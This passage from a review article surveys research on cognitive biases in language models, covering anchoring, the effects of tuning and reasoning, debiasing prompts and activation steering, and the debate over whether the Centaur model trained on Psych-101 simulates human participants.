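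To save computing power, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which could have understated the effect of tuning. But they saw the same pattern in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or another set of conversations.

The two studies' findings are fairly consistent. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero on the certainty effect and on belief bias. The biases emerged with tuning, but the pretrained model influenced their direction more than tuning did. The same may be true of the omission bias and the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base version. They did not give the same chatbot training to a different base model, so they could not tell.

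In this experiment, "pretraining" includes a model's architecture and size as well as the text it learned from, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. The experiment also doesn't cover RLHF or reasoning training, which most current chatbots have had.

### Giving a model more time to reason

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If a language model's written reasoning works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias.

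To test this, Kraishan used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' scenarios. He gave each version of a scenario to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, ten times at each reasoning setting. Reasoning can be turned off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so he compared each model's answers with reasoning on and off. It can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so he compared those with related models that do not reason.

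On a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores the direction of bias, the reasoning models averaged 0.031 higher than the models without reasoning (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). This increase could easily be due to chance. But any benefit from reasoning on these items was probably small, since the largest plausible reduction was 0.01 and the models without reasoning averaged roughly 0.25.

Kraishan also tried to vary how long the models reasoned by setting a ceiling on the number of tokens. The models used these amounts on average:

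| Reasoning tokens used | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three token ceilings, apparently because the service that relayed the requests converted each ceiling to the same general level of effort. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest ceiling in 79% of its calls. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decrease in bias in any model as the number rose. Only Claude's reasoning varied much, from nothing to several hundred tokens, so the experiment can't show what several thousand extra tokens would do.

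The six biases also went in different directions. Only anchoring went in the human direction. It was positive in all seven models and averaged +0.163, about 1.6 steps on an eleven-option scale. Like framing and loss aversion, confirmation bias (−0.139) and escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing plan, −0.070) leaned against the human direction in every model. With just five items per bias, only the framing reversal was reliable. Availability was close to zero.

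The main result uses a measure that ignores direction, so it counts a reversed bias as bias. A model that used its reasoning to calculate payoffs could therefore score as more biased, because choosing the higher average payoff counts as reversed loss aversion. This makes the comparison a poor test of whether reasoning improves judgement in general. Scores for anchoring alone ranged from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude without reasoning. Reasoning may therefore reduce anchoring, but anchoring also did not fall reliably as the number of reasoning tokens increased.

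### Why studies of anchoring disagree

Other researchers have found less anchoring in reasoning models. Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on 100 questions, and the two reasoning models showed anchoring least often, Qwen3 on 22% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%. GPT-4o showed it on 27%, only about two questions more than DeepSeek-R1, and the smallest model on about 60%. Neither reasoning model was compared with an otherwise similar model without reasoning, so their low rates may come from their size or other training.

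Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, studied anchoring in negotiations. A seller model and a buyer model haggled over 161 products from a dataset of online bargaining. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored the result for the buyer as

buyer's utility = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) ÷ (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

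Suppose the seller is aiming for $200 and the buyer for $100. The researchers' rule then sets the buyer's highest acceptable price at $170. When GPT-4o played both sides, the buyer's average utility was −0.04 without the instruction and −0.41 with it. In this example, those averages correspond to paying about $173 and $199. The 0.37 drop in utility is the buyer's susceptibility to the anchor. When Takenami and colleagues kept the same seller and changed the buyer, the reasoning models o1 and QwQ were less susceptible.

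A less susceptible model can still get a worse deal. Llama 3 lost 0.63 when it played both sides, far more than GPT-4o, but its buyers still averaged −0.21 after the high opening price, compared with −0.41 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o lost less because its buyers were already overpaying without the high opening price.

A high opening price can also raise the final price without distorting anyone's judgement. In 100 games between two copies of GPT-4, *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.716 between the first price and the final one. It also found that both sides tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers. A buyer who offers $100 and then splits the difference will pay $150 if the seller opened at $200 and $180 if the seller opened at $260, whatever the buyer thinks the product is worth. A reasoning model may be less affected by the anchor because it bargains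 better.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that anchoring persisted in stronger models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 forecasting questions, such as what the temperature would be in Ottawa on Sunday. The control prompt included a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's 68°F, and the treatment prompts added another number, such as one forecaster's prediction of 60°F or another's of 76°F. The models' answers closely followed such predictions. On one question with predictions 16 units apart, GPT-4o's average answers were 15.3 apart. The gap was 15.9 with chain-of-thought prompting and 15.6 with an instruction to ignore the prediction.

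These results conflict less than they seem to. None of Lou and Sun's models had reasoning training, so the failure of chain-of-thought prompting doesn't contradict a benefit in models with that training. The anchors in their study were also evidence, because a forecaster may know something, and a model that reasons well might be right to move towards the forecast.

The tests also differ in what a model can reason from. A model that doesn't remember how many fjords Norway has can estimate the number from the length of the coast. It cannot do this in Kraishan's budget scenarios, because they have no right answer and contain little besides the anchor that bears on the amount. This explanation fits Bose's results with gpt-oss-120B, which ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions and followed them almost completely for invented goods. A direct test would switch reasoning on and off in the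 same model, on both kinds of question, and present the same number once as random and once as coming from a reliable source.

### Prompts that try to reduce bias

Kraishan also told the models in the anchoring scenarios to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, or about 9% of the effect, and it rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. The result just missed significance (p = .057). With only five items, counting how many moved in each direction could not reach significance either, since all five would move the same way by chance 6.25% of the time. There is also some evidence that mentioning the anchor does not in itself protect against anchoring. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on the questions where the model was anchored.

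Huang and colleagues tried several other prompts on two small models. The table gives the percentage of questions that showed anchoring. "Comparison" means the two-step questions, and "unrelated" means those that only mention an irrelevant number.

| Prompt | Llama 8B, comparison | Llama 8B, unrelated | Qwen 7B, comparison | Qwen 7B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
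| Think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Add background facts | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Revise the first answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Set a standard, then answer | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

The last prompt asks the model to decide how it will judge the question before answering. This halved anchoring on comparison questions for Llama and reduced it for Qwen, but both models did worse on the unrelated numbers. No prompt helped in all four columns. Fine-tuning the models on their own unanchored conversations made little difference on the comparison questions.

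Lou and Sun had more success with a prompt that included both the high and the low prediction. On 8 of the 12 questions with a forecaster's prediction, GPT-4's answer was almost the same with both predictions as with neither. In all eight, the original answer lay between the two predictions, so shifts towards each would offset each other. When both predictions were on the same side of the original answer, GPT-4's answer still shifted. On one such question, it answered 16 with neither prediction and 22 with both.

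Another idea is to ask for several estimates. Averaging a person's own repeated guesses can give a better answer than the first guess alone. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was. One question was about Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol said 2%. Asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is

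0.15 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.925%

Jhang compared the two formats in experiments on anchoring, hindsight, base rates, the conjunction fallacy and status-quo bias, using recent models that included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference in the predicted direction. Only one of those differences was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, and asking for five estimates increased its error. The right answer is 100%, and no estimate can be higher, so any spread among the five lowers their average.

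A later experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on problems with an exact Bayesian answer by 2.75 percentage points, and widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of a question by 3.88 points. Using the weights in the average, instead of counting all the estimates equally, changed these figures by less than 0.07 points, so the extra request had made the estimates themselves worse. Prompting the model to write out a short calculation brought the error on the Bayesian problems close to the minimum, which suggests that reasoning helps most when there is something to calculate.

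### What the user says first

Most bias tests ask the question in a new conversation, but people usually ask for advice in the middle of one. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, from August 2026, tests whether a user's biased message makes a model more biased. The researchers gave eight models scenarios for nine biases under three conditions: with no message from the user about the situation, with a neutral one, and with a biased one. The neutral message is needed because a biased message both turns a single question into a conversation and adds a biased opinion.

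For Llama 3.1 8B, the average size of the bias was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 with a neutral message and 0.401 with a biased one. Adding a neutral message raised the bias by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035, for a net increase of 0.051. Someone who compared only the no-message and biased-message conditions would have wrongly attributed that increase to the user's bias.

A neutral message increased bias by 0.019 to 0.086 in seven of the eight models and reduced it by 0.101 in the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one significantly lowered bias in five models and significantly raised it only in Claude. The researchers suggest that an obviously biased message makes a model more cautious, but they did not test this explanation.

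The models did not pick up the specific bias the user expressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message with the same bias as the scenario had about the same effect as one with a different bias (−0.020 and −0.026), and the other models showed no bias-specific effect either. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that became consistently stronger in all eight models, and it did so whichever bias the user expressed.

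The rise in scores after a neutral message may not reflect more human-like bias. The researchers used Malberg and colleagues' scoring rule but ignored the sign, so a model whose answers became more erratic would also score higher. They also graded some single choices as 0, 0.5 or 1 and treated the results as equivalent to scores from pairs of answers. Other language models, not people, checked that the users' messages expressed the intended bias. All eight models are from 2024, and each conversation had only one message of this kind.

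### Changing a model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can change these numbers and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B to find where an anchor has its effect. They disrupted the activations, then restored them one token and one layer at a time to see which brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the early layers, up to about the middle of the model. They tested only ten questions, all of which had already shown anchoring.

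*CogBias*, from April 2026, goes further and tries to remove biases this way. It covers four families: judgement biases such as anchoring, effects of how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B picked the first option in 77–79% of opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. A debiasing instruction in the prompt made choices much less dependent on position but slightly worsened the judgement biases.

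For Llama and Qwen, the researchers then looked for a pattern of activations that goes with each family of biases. They ran each question with two kinds of advice. For response habits, one version of the advice was that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration", and the other was that order is not a reliable sign of quality. A simple classifier identified which version was in the prompt from the model's activations, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

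This does not show that the researchers located the biases, because the classifier learned to recognise the advice in the prompt, and a model can register advice without following it. In an earlier version of the experiment, only one of the two prompts contained an instruction, and the researchers concluded that their classifier was just detecting it. In the new design, both prompts contain an instruction, but they still give opposite advice in different words.

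A better test is whether changing the activations changes the answers. The average difference between the activations under the two kinds of advice gives a direction, **v**. To steer the model away from the bias, the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the activations **h** in one layer:

**h**′ = **h** − *α***v**

The researchers tried 31 values of the strength, *α*, in each of three layers, with 100 questions for each family. The best settings reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. Choosing the best of 93 settings tends to exaggerate an effect unless new questions confirm it.

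Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions the researchers had found did only 1.6% better. A direction from one family reduced the bias score about as much on the other families (0.13 on average) as on its own (0.14). Most of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual way of answering rather than from removing a particular bias.

The side effects of steering depended on the model. Llama's average score on 25 tests of other abilities fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered it away from judgement biases and by 10.8 points when they steered it away from presentation effects. Steering Qwen away from the other two families of bias lowered its score by about one point or less.

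## Comparing a model with human participants

Most of the tests so far use only one fact about people, the direction in which a manipulation moves them. A model that stands in for human participants has to match more than that, so researchers compare models with records of what particular people did.

### Three standards of likeness

Suppose 100 people play a game with two slot machines. Half of them switch machines after 90% of their losses and the other half after 10%. If everyone loses equally often, people switch after 50% of losses on average.

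A model that switches after half of its losses in every run has the same average as these people but not the same spread, because none of them switches after half of their losses. A model that switches after 90% of losses in half of its runs and after 10% in the rest matches both the average and the spread. Neither result shows that a model can predict one person's 41st choice from their first 40, which requires matching people's choices trial by trial.

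The right standard depends on what the model is used for. A researcher who wants to know how large an effect to expect in a new study needs a model that matches the human average, while one who studies differences between people needs a model that matches the spread. Passing the trial-by-trial test doesn't guarantee either match, because a model can predict people's choices well and still behave unlike them when it does the task on its own.

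### Averages and spreads in recent models

Wu and colleagues used CogGym, their collection of 258 experiments, to compare the averages and spreads of 50 models' responses with those of human responses. The table gives the best results.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to people's average answers (R²), best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| The same fit between two halves of the human participants | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
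| Distance from people's spread of answers, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| The same distance between two halves of the participants | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

R² is the square of the correlation between the model's average answers and people's, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. If people rate three stories 40, 50 and 60 on average and a model rates them 10, 50 and 90, R² is 1, although the model's differences are four times as large. Researchers who want to predict the size of an effect also need to compare the averages directly.

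The distances in the table range from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. When Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly, its answers hardly varied, so they asked it to write out a distribution over the possible answers instead. The score therefore measures how well a model can describe a distribution. Someone who ran the model 100 times in place of 100 people would get answers much too similar to each other.

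The figures for two halves of the same participants are a very high standard, since even a new group of people may not reach it. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages had a mean R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. The model matched the original results much less closely than the new participants did, but this gap is smaller than the one in the table between the model and the split halves.

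Wu and colleagues argue against the explanation that Gemini differs from people because it makes fewer mistakes. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini resembled people more in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. But the researchers had looked for experiments in which people do nearly as well as possible, so the result is weak evidence about problems like Linda's, where most people make the same error and a more accurate model would resemble them less.

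Larger open-weight models fitted people's average responses better. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models had no detectable advantage on text or images, though they did slightly better on video. Memorization of the original papers doesn't seem to explain the fit. Gemini gave the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but how close its answer came to the title barely predicted its fit to the human data (r = 0.108). This is only a partial check, because a model might have memorized a result but not the paper's title.

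### Psych-101 and Centaur

CogGym's questions are separate, so it can't test whether a model predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to do this. They presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025) as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

Psych-101 is a dataset of 160 psychology experiments rewritten as text. Each document contains one participant's whole session: the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. The dataset covers 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices, in tasks that include slot machines, gambles, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories.

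Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B trained further on these sessions. Training corrected only the model's predictions of people's choices, not its predictions of the instructions. It left the original weights unchanged and adjusted a small set of added ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. It took about five days on a single graphics processor. The team also made a smaller version, Minitaur, from Llama 3.1 8B.

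### Scoring a forecast

At each point in a session, Centaur gives a probability to every possible choice. The score depends on the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. If that probability is *p*ₙ for choice *n*, the average negative log-likelihood over *N* choices is

NLL = −(1/*N*) Σₙ ln *p*ₙ

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four choices that a person then made. The penalties are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, and their average is 0.51. More than half of the total comes from the last choice, to which the model gave a low probability. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

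Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models such as the Rescorla–Wagner rule for learning from rewards. Cognitive models are small sets of equations that psychologists write for a particular kind of task. They then tested Centaur on tasks that were not in the training data.

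| Average NLL | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 64% would have an NLL of 0.44. The corresponding probabilities for Llama and the cognitive models are 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The gain seems to come specifically from the human data, since versions of Llama that other developers had trained for reasoning or following instructions did no better than the original.

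The comparison is uneven, and some of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models may come from how those models were fitted. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. A cognitive model with a single learning rate must treat slow and fast learners alike, while Centaur can use the session so far to adjust its forecasts to the person.

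For new tasks, the researchers took the cognitive models' parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. For the game with three slot machines, they used parameters from the two-machine Horizon task, and the resulting score of 0.98 was not far from guessing. Llama didn't depend on parameters from another task, so it is the better comparison here, and Centaur clearly beat it. The three-machine game was also not entirely new, because Psych-101 contains other games with more than three machines. The logical reasoning task did cover a new subject, because the researchers had excluded all such studies from Psych-101.

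### Forecasting a person and behaving like one

All the scores in the table come from predictive tests, in which the model sees what the person has done so far. Such a test can reward a model that doesn't understand the task. Suppose a person makes 100 choices between two slot machines. Machine A pays more often for the first 50 rounds and machine B after that. The person stays with A, notices the change, switches once to B and stays there. A simple rule gives a probability of 0.95 to repeating the last choice, whatever it was. Over the 99 opportunities to repeat or switch, it scores

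(98 × −ln 0.95 + 1 × −ln 0.05) ÷ 99 ≈ 0.08

This is far better than the 0.69 for guessing, even though the rule doesn't use any information about reward. The switch is the one choice that shows the person has learned about the change, and the rule gave it a probability of only 5%. After the switch, the rule predicts B from the person's own record of choices.

In a generative test, the rule has to generate the choices itself. It would switch machines about five times, at random moments, and would be as likely to switch away from the better machine as to it. Its choices would look clearly different from those of the person it had predicted so well.

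Binz and colleagues call this "a much stronger test" and ran it on three tasks. In the Horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points and people earned 52.78, and they explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. The researchers confirmed statistically that the averages were within 3 points of each other. But people's scores had a standard deviation of 2.90, so a 3-point difference would not have been small.

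The two-step task gave better evidence about whether Centaur's behavior varies as people's does. Some of its runs looked like pure planning, some like pure repetition of whatever had been rewarded, and others like a mixture, and people show the same range. In the last task, participants predicted another player's moves in simple economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent. People in the original study had also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

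Namazova and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three tasks. They are interested in simulating participants, which doesn't require a model to work as the mind does. They compare a simulator of participants with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Such a simulator could be just as useful, but only if its behaviour were realistic.

The first task was a game like the one above. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices in the test data better than Llama 3.1 70B. When it played by itself, however, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end, and in others it chose each machine about half the time. Llama adapted to the swap more normally.

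The test data for this task came from a simulated learner that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, so the result can't show how well Centaur forecasts people in this game. It does show that a predictive test and a generative test can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Centaur's failure to switch is also unlike human behaviour, since earlier studies found that people switch machines within several rounds of a swap.

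For the Horizon task, the researchers had records from 31 people and kept six people's records for testing forecasts. Centaur forecast those six people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did. When Centaur played the task itself, having more choices left did not affect it the way it affects people. People given six choices explore at first and then settle on the better machine, but Centaur's rate of good choices didn't rise in a comparable way.

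This seems to contradict the human-like exploration that Binz and colleagues found in the same task, but the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and one fitted number for exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the rate of good choices from round to round. A player can earn a normal total without showing the normal pattern across rounds. Calculating all of these measures from the same runs would show whether this explains the disagreement.

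The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. The participant matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns after each card whether that rule was right. The correct rule changes without warning. The human data came from 375 students, a fifth of whom were held out for testing.

Here a cognitive model beat Centaur at both predicting people's choices and producing human-like ones. Centaur was less accurate than people, and more often kept a rule after being shown that the rule was wrong or dropped one after being shown that it was right. Replacing spaceships with magic carpets in the two-step task had not caused this kind of failure, probably because the underlying task was the same as in training.

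Researchers can rely on predictive scores if they only want to forecast the next choice of a person already in an experiment, at least for tasks close to those in Psych-101. But if they want to try out a new experiment before recruiting anyone, one of the uses Binz and colleagues suggest, the model has to produce every choice itself.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked how much Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. They altered its prompts in three ways on the four tasks where it had done best.

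| Prompt | What it contained | Tasks on which Centaur beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions and the record of the session | 4 of 4 |
| No instructions | Only the record | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | An order always to output the letter J, then the record | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | The letters the person had pressed | 2 of 4 |

Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* removed only the crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. Liu and Ding later wanted to rule out that Centaur might have worked out the task from the remaining instructions.

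They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns in the data. But two of their three altered prompts still reveal the task. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Each entry in the record describes a tree, names the garden, and gives the key the person pressed and the points they received. If the person rejected the tree, the entry also gives the points they would have received for planting it. A reader could work out the game from a few such entries, so predicting choices well without the instructions doesn't show that the model ignored meaning.

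The result with the misleading instruction is also hard to interpret. Liu and Ding reason that a model that followed the instruction would always answer J. But Centaur was trained to predict what a person will do, and the record shows a person who doesn't always press J. A sensible forecaster would conclude that this person isn't following the instruction. Centaur may be bad at obeying instructions without failing to understand them.

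The clearest result is that Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks when the prompts contained only letters. It must have used regularities in the sequence of key presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. The simple repetition rule does well for the same reason. This result also counts against using the cognitive models as the benchmark, since Centaur beat two of them without any information about the task.

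Centaur nevertheless did significantly better with its original prompts than with any of the altered ones on all four tasks, so it makes some use of the missing information. Liu and Ding suggest, however, that the original prompts may also have helped by resembling its training data. Without the instructions or with the misleading instruction, Centaur beat the untrained Llama on only two of the four tasks, so much of its advantage over Llama depends on a normal prompt.

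Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* makes these results sound more damaging than they are. It describes Centaur as overfitted, meaning it had memorised patterns in its training data and would do poorly on anything new. Liu and Ding raise overfitting as a possibility, but they did not test Centaur on new tasks, and the model had already done well on new people and several new tasks. The article mentions this near the end.

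The article also says that Centaur kept choosing "the correct answers" after being told to choose option A. The actual instruction was to output J, and the score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. The article's figure of "up to 64% accuracy across a series of psychological experiments" appears to come from the economic games alone. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in the same article, gives a more balanced view. He says four tasks can't refute the wider project, but Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof.

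### Digit lists and reaction times

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur outside the conditions recorded in its data. Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, and Centaur predicted people's answers better than a cognitive model did. But Bowers (2025) reported in a series of posts that when Centaur was given longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Other language models also far exceed the human span of about seven digits, so training on human choices seems not to have removed this difference.

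In a task that measures how quickly people react to a signal, Centaur could answer accurately in 1 millisecond when asked to, which is faster than any person can react. The model works only with text, so this is presumably a time within the simulated experiment and not the computer's speed. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Together with the other terms in their statistical model, it explained 87% of the variation in those times. That result depends on choices people made under normal conditions, so it doesn't show that Centaur has any human limit on speed.

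These tests resemble ordinary research, since memory researchers commonly change the length of a list. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find which version of an experiment would produce the largest effect, which means testing conditions for which no human data exist. A model with no limit on its memory would mislead researchers designing a memory experiment. This weakness matters less in experiments on choosing between gambles, which depend little on memory.

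In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues make the general objection that nobody had given Centaur severe tests, meaning tests for the particular effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart. A model can score well on average over thousands of choices without showing such an effect, just as the repetition rule scored well without learning. They also argue that predicting behavior, even correctly, does not explain it. They still regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource for training and testing models.

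Other scientists were similarly divided. In a Science news story reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Federico Adolfi of the Max Planck Society expected stricter tests to break the model easily and called 160 experiments "a grain of sand" compared with everything the mind can do. Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland thought some of the paper's claims were too sweeping but the work might prove useful in the long run.

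### Matching Centaur without its training

If an ordinary language model could predict people's choices as well as Centaur does, Centaur's training on ten million choices would matter less. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues tested this on the two-step task in *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* (2026). They gave five models a file describing how the task pays out and had them predict 300 human decisions. The scores ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. On the magic-carpet version of the task, Centaur's published score was 0.51 and the cognitive model's was 0.61.

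Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit to behaviour doesn't require Centaur's training, let alone a human-like mind. They warn that the scores are not strictly comparable. Centaur's score comes directly from its probabilities, but the commercial services did not consistently provide probabilities, so the researchers asked for each decision 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's. If 90 of the 150 answers matched, the estimated probability was 0.6 and the penalty was 0.51.

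The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, yet each model gave the person's answer at least once for every one of the 300 decisions. That much variation is surprising at this setting and makes the estimates harder to trust. The researchers also had to infer the variability of Centaur's scores from published confidence intervals. In their approximate tests, four of the five models did significantly worse than Centaur, while the difference between Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur could have been due to chance.

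A control experiment raises a more serious problem. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the current round's reward from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, both nearly as bad as guessing. People learn the reward only after they choose. If the original file revealed it in advance, the models had information that the participants lacked, and their earlier scores can't be compared with Centaur's. The researchers say only that the fit depends heavily on the information they supplied. Either way, the study is weak evidence that untrained models can match Centaur.

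The LAPITHS framework also grades how plausible a system is as a model of the mind. Centaur received 0.42 out of 1. It scored 0.96 for matching human behaviour in the two-step task, 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.17 for using the mechanisms that theories of human learning describe. Mechanisms count for half of the total, so the low grade largely reflects that weighting. One requirement is that each reward changes the model's parameters during the task. Any language model that learns only from its prompt would fail this requirement, even if its choices matched human choices exactly.

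The high score for behaviour is also open to question. It includes full marks for making human-like errors, which Da Pelo and colleagues based on the generative runs that Binz and colleagues had published for this one task. The score does not include the failures that Namazova and colleagues found in other tasks.

Centaur's developers do not appear to have published a reply to any of these critiques. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when its article came out. Marcel Binz, who led the project, gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to use and evaluate the model, though this doesn't mean he agrees with their conclusions. His team has released Centaur and Psych-101, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model by itself on the other experiments and check whether it shows the effects those experiments were designed to measure.

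## Judging whether a shared bias shows understanding or imitation

A language model that makes the same mistake as people may have learned it from them, arrived at it for similar reasons, or produced it by a process quite unlike human thought. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the problems, the training data or the model itself.

### Rival readings and what they predict

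The simplest explanation for a shared bias is copying. Malberg and colleagues think that training probably passes human biases on to models. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher, points out in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (The Brown Daily Herald, January 2026) that training a model to predict human language rewards it for mimicking human thinking. Human-like behaviour alone therefore can't show whether models and people share any deeper principles.

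Another explanation is that different systems develop similar habits because they face similar tasks and limits, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes. Salvatore and colleagues explain the U-shaped memory curve this way. David Badre, who chairs Brown University's department of cognitive and psychological sciences, told the Herald that a recent study suggests networks are "relying on similar underlying computations" rather than just simulating people.

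Other researchers accept that the models' answers match people's but think the processes behind them differ. Liu and Ding, for example, believe Centaur relies on superficial patterns. The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further and argues that language models work on the form of text without engaging with its meaning.

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, replies to Floridi that "real understanding" belongs in the debate only if its presence or absence makes some detectable or explanatory difference. This is a rule about which claims to take seriously, so it makes no predictions about biases. The other explanations do:

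| | Copying | Shared pressures | Different processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | Bias persists only if the model learned a habit and not just particular answers | Bias persists where the task creates the same pressure | Errors diverge from people's |
| Training without human text | No bias | Bias appears | No clear prediction |
| Amplified or reversed biases | Amplification possible, reversal unexpected | Both possible where a model's limits differ from people's | Both expected |
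| Changes to the model's internals | Removing the bias need not harm the ability | Removing the bias tends to harm the ability | The mechanism differs from the human one |

Copying can amplify a bias. A model at a temperature of zero always gives its most probable answer, so a mistake in 60% of the training text could appear in every reply. A model could also learn people's answers without learning how people reach them, so it could produce the same bias through a different process.

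### What a bias requires of a model

A program can show a bias without understanding anything. One that always prints "A" has the strongest possible bias toward option A. A slightly more complex program, which averages its own estimate with any number in the question, will show anchoring.

Belief bias requires some knowledge of the world. To show it, a model has to judge an argument with the conclusion "some dogs are canines" differently from one with the conclusion "some dogs are cats", even when the two have the same form. Knowing which words tend to appear together isn't enough, because "dogs" and "cats" often do. Unlike a preference for option A, belief bias is therefore evidence that a model is sensitive to content.

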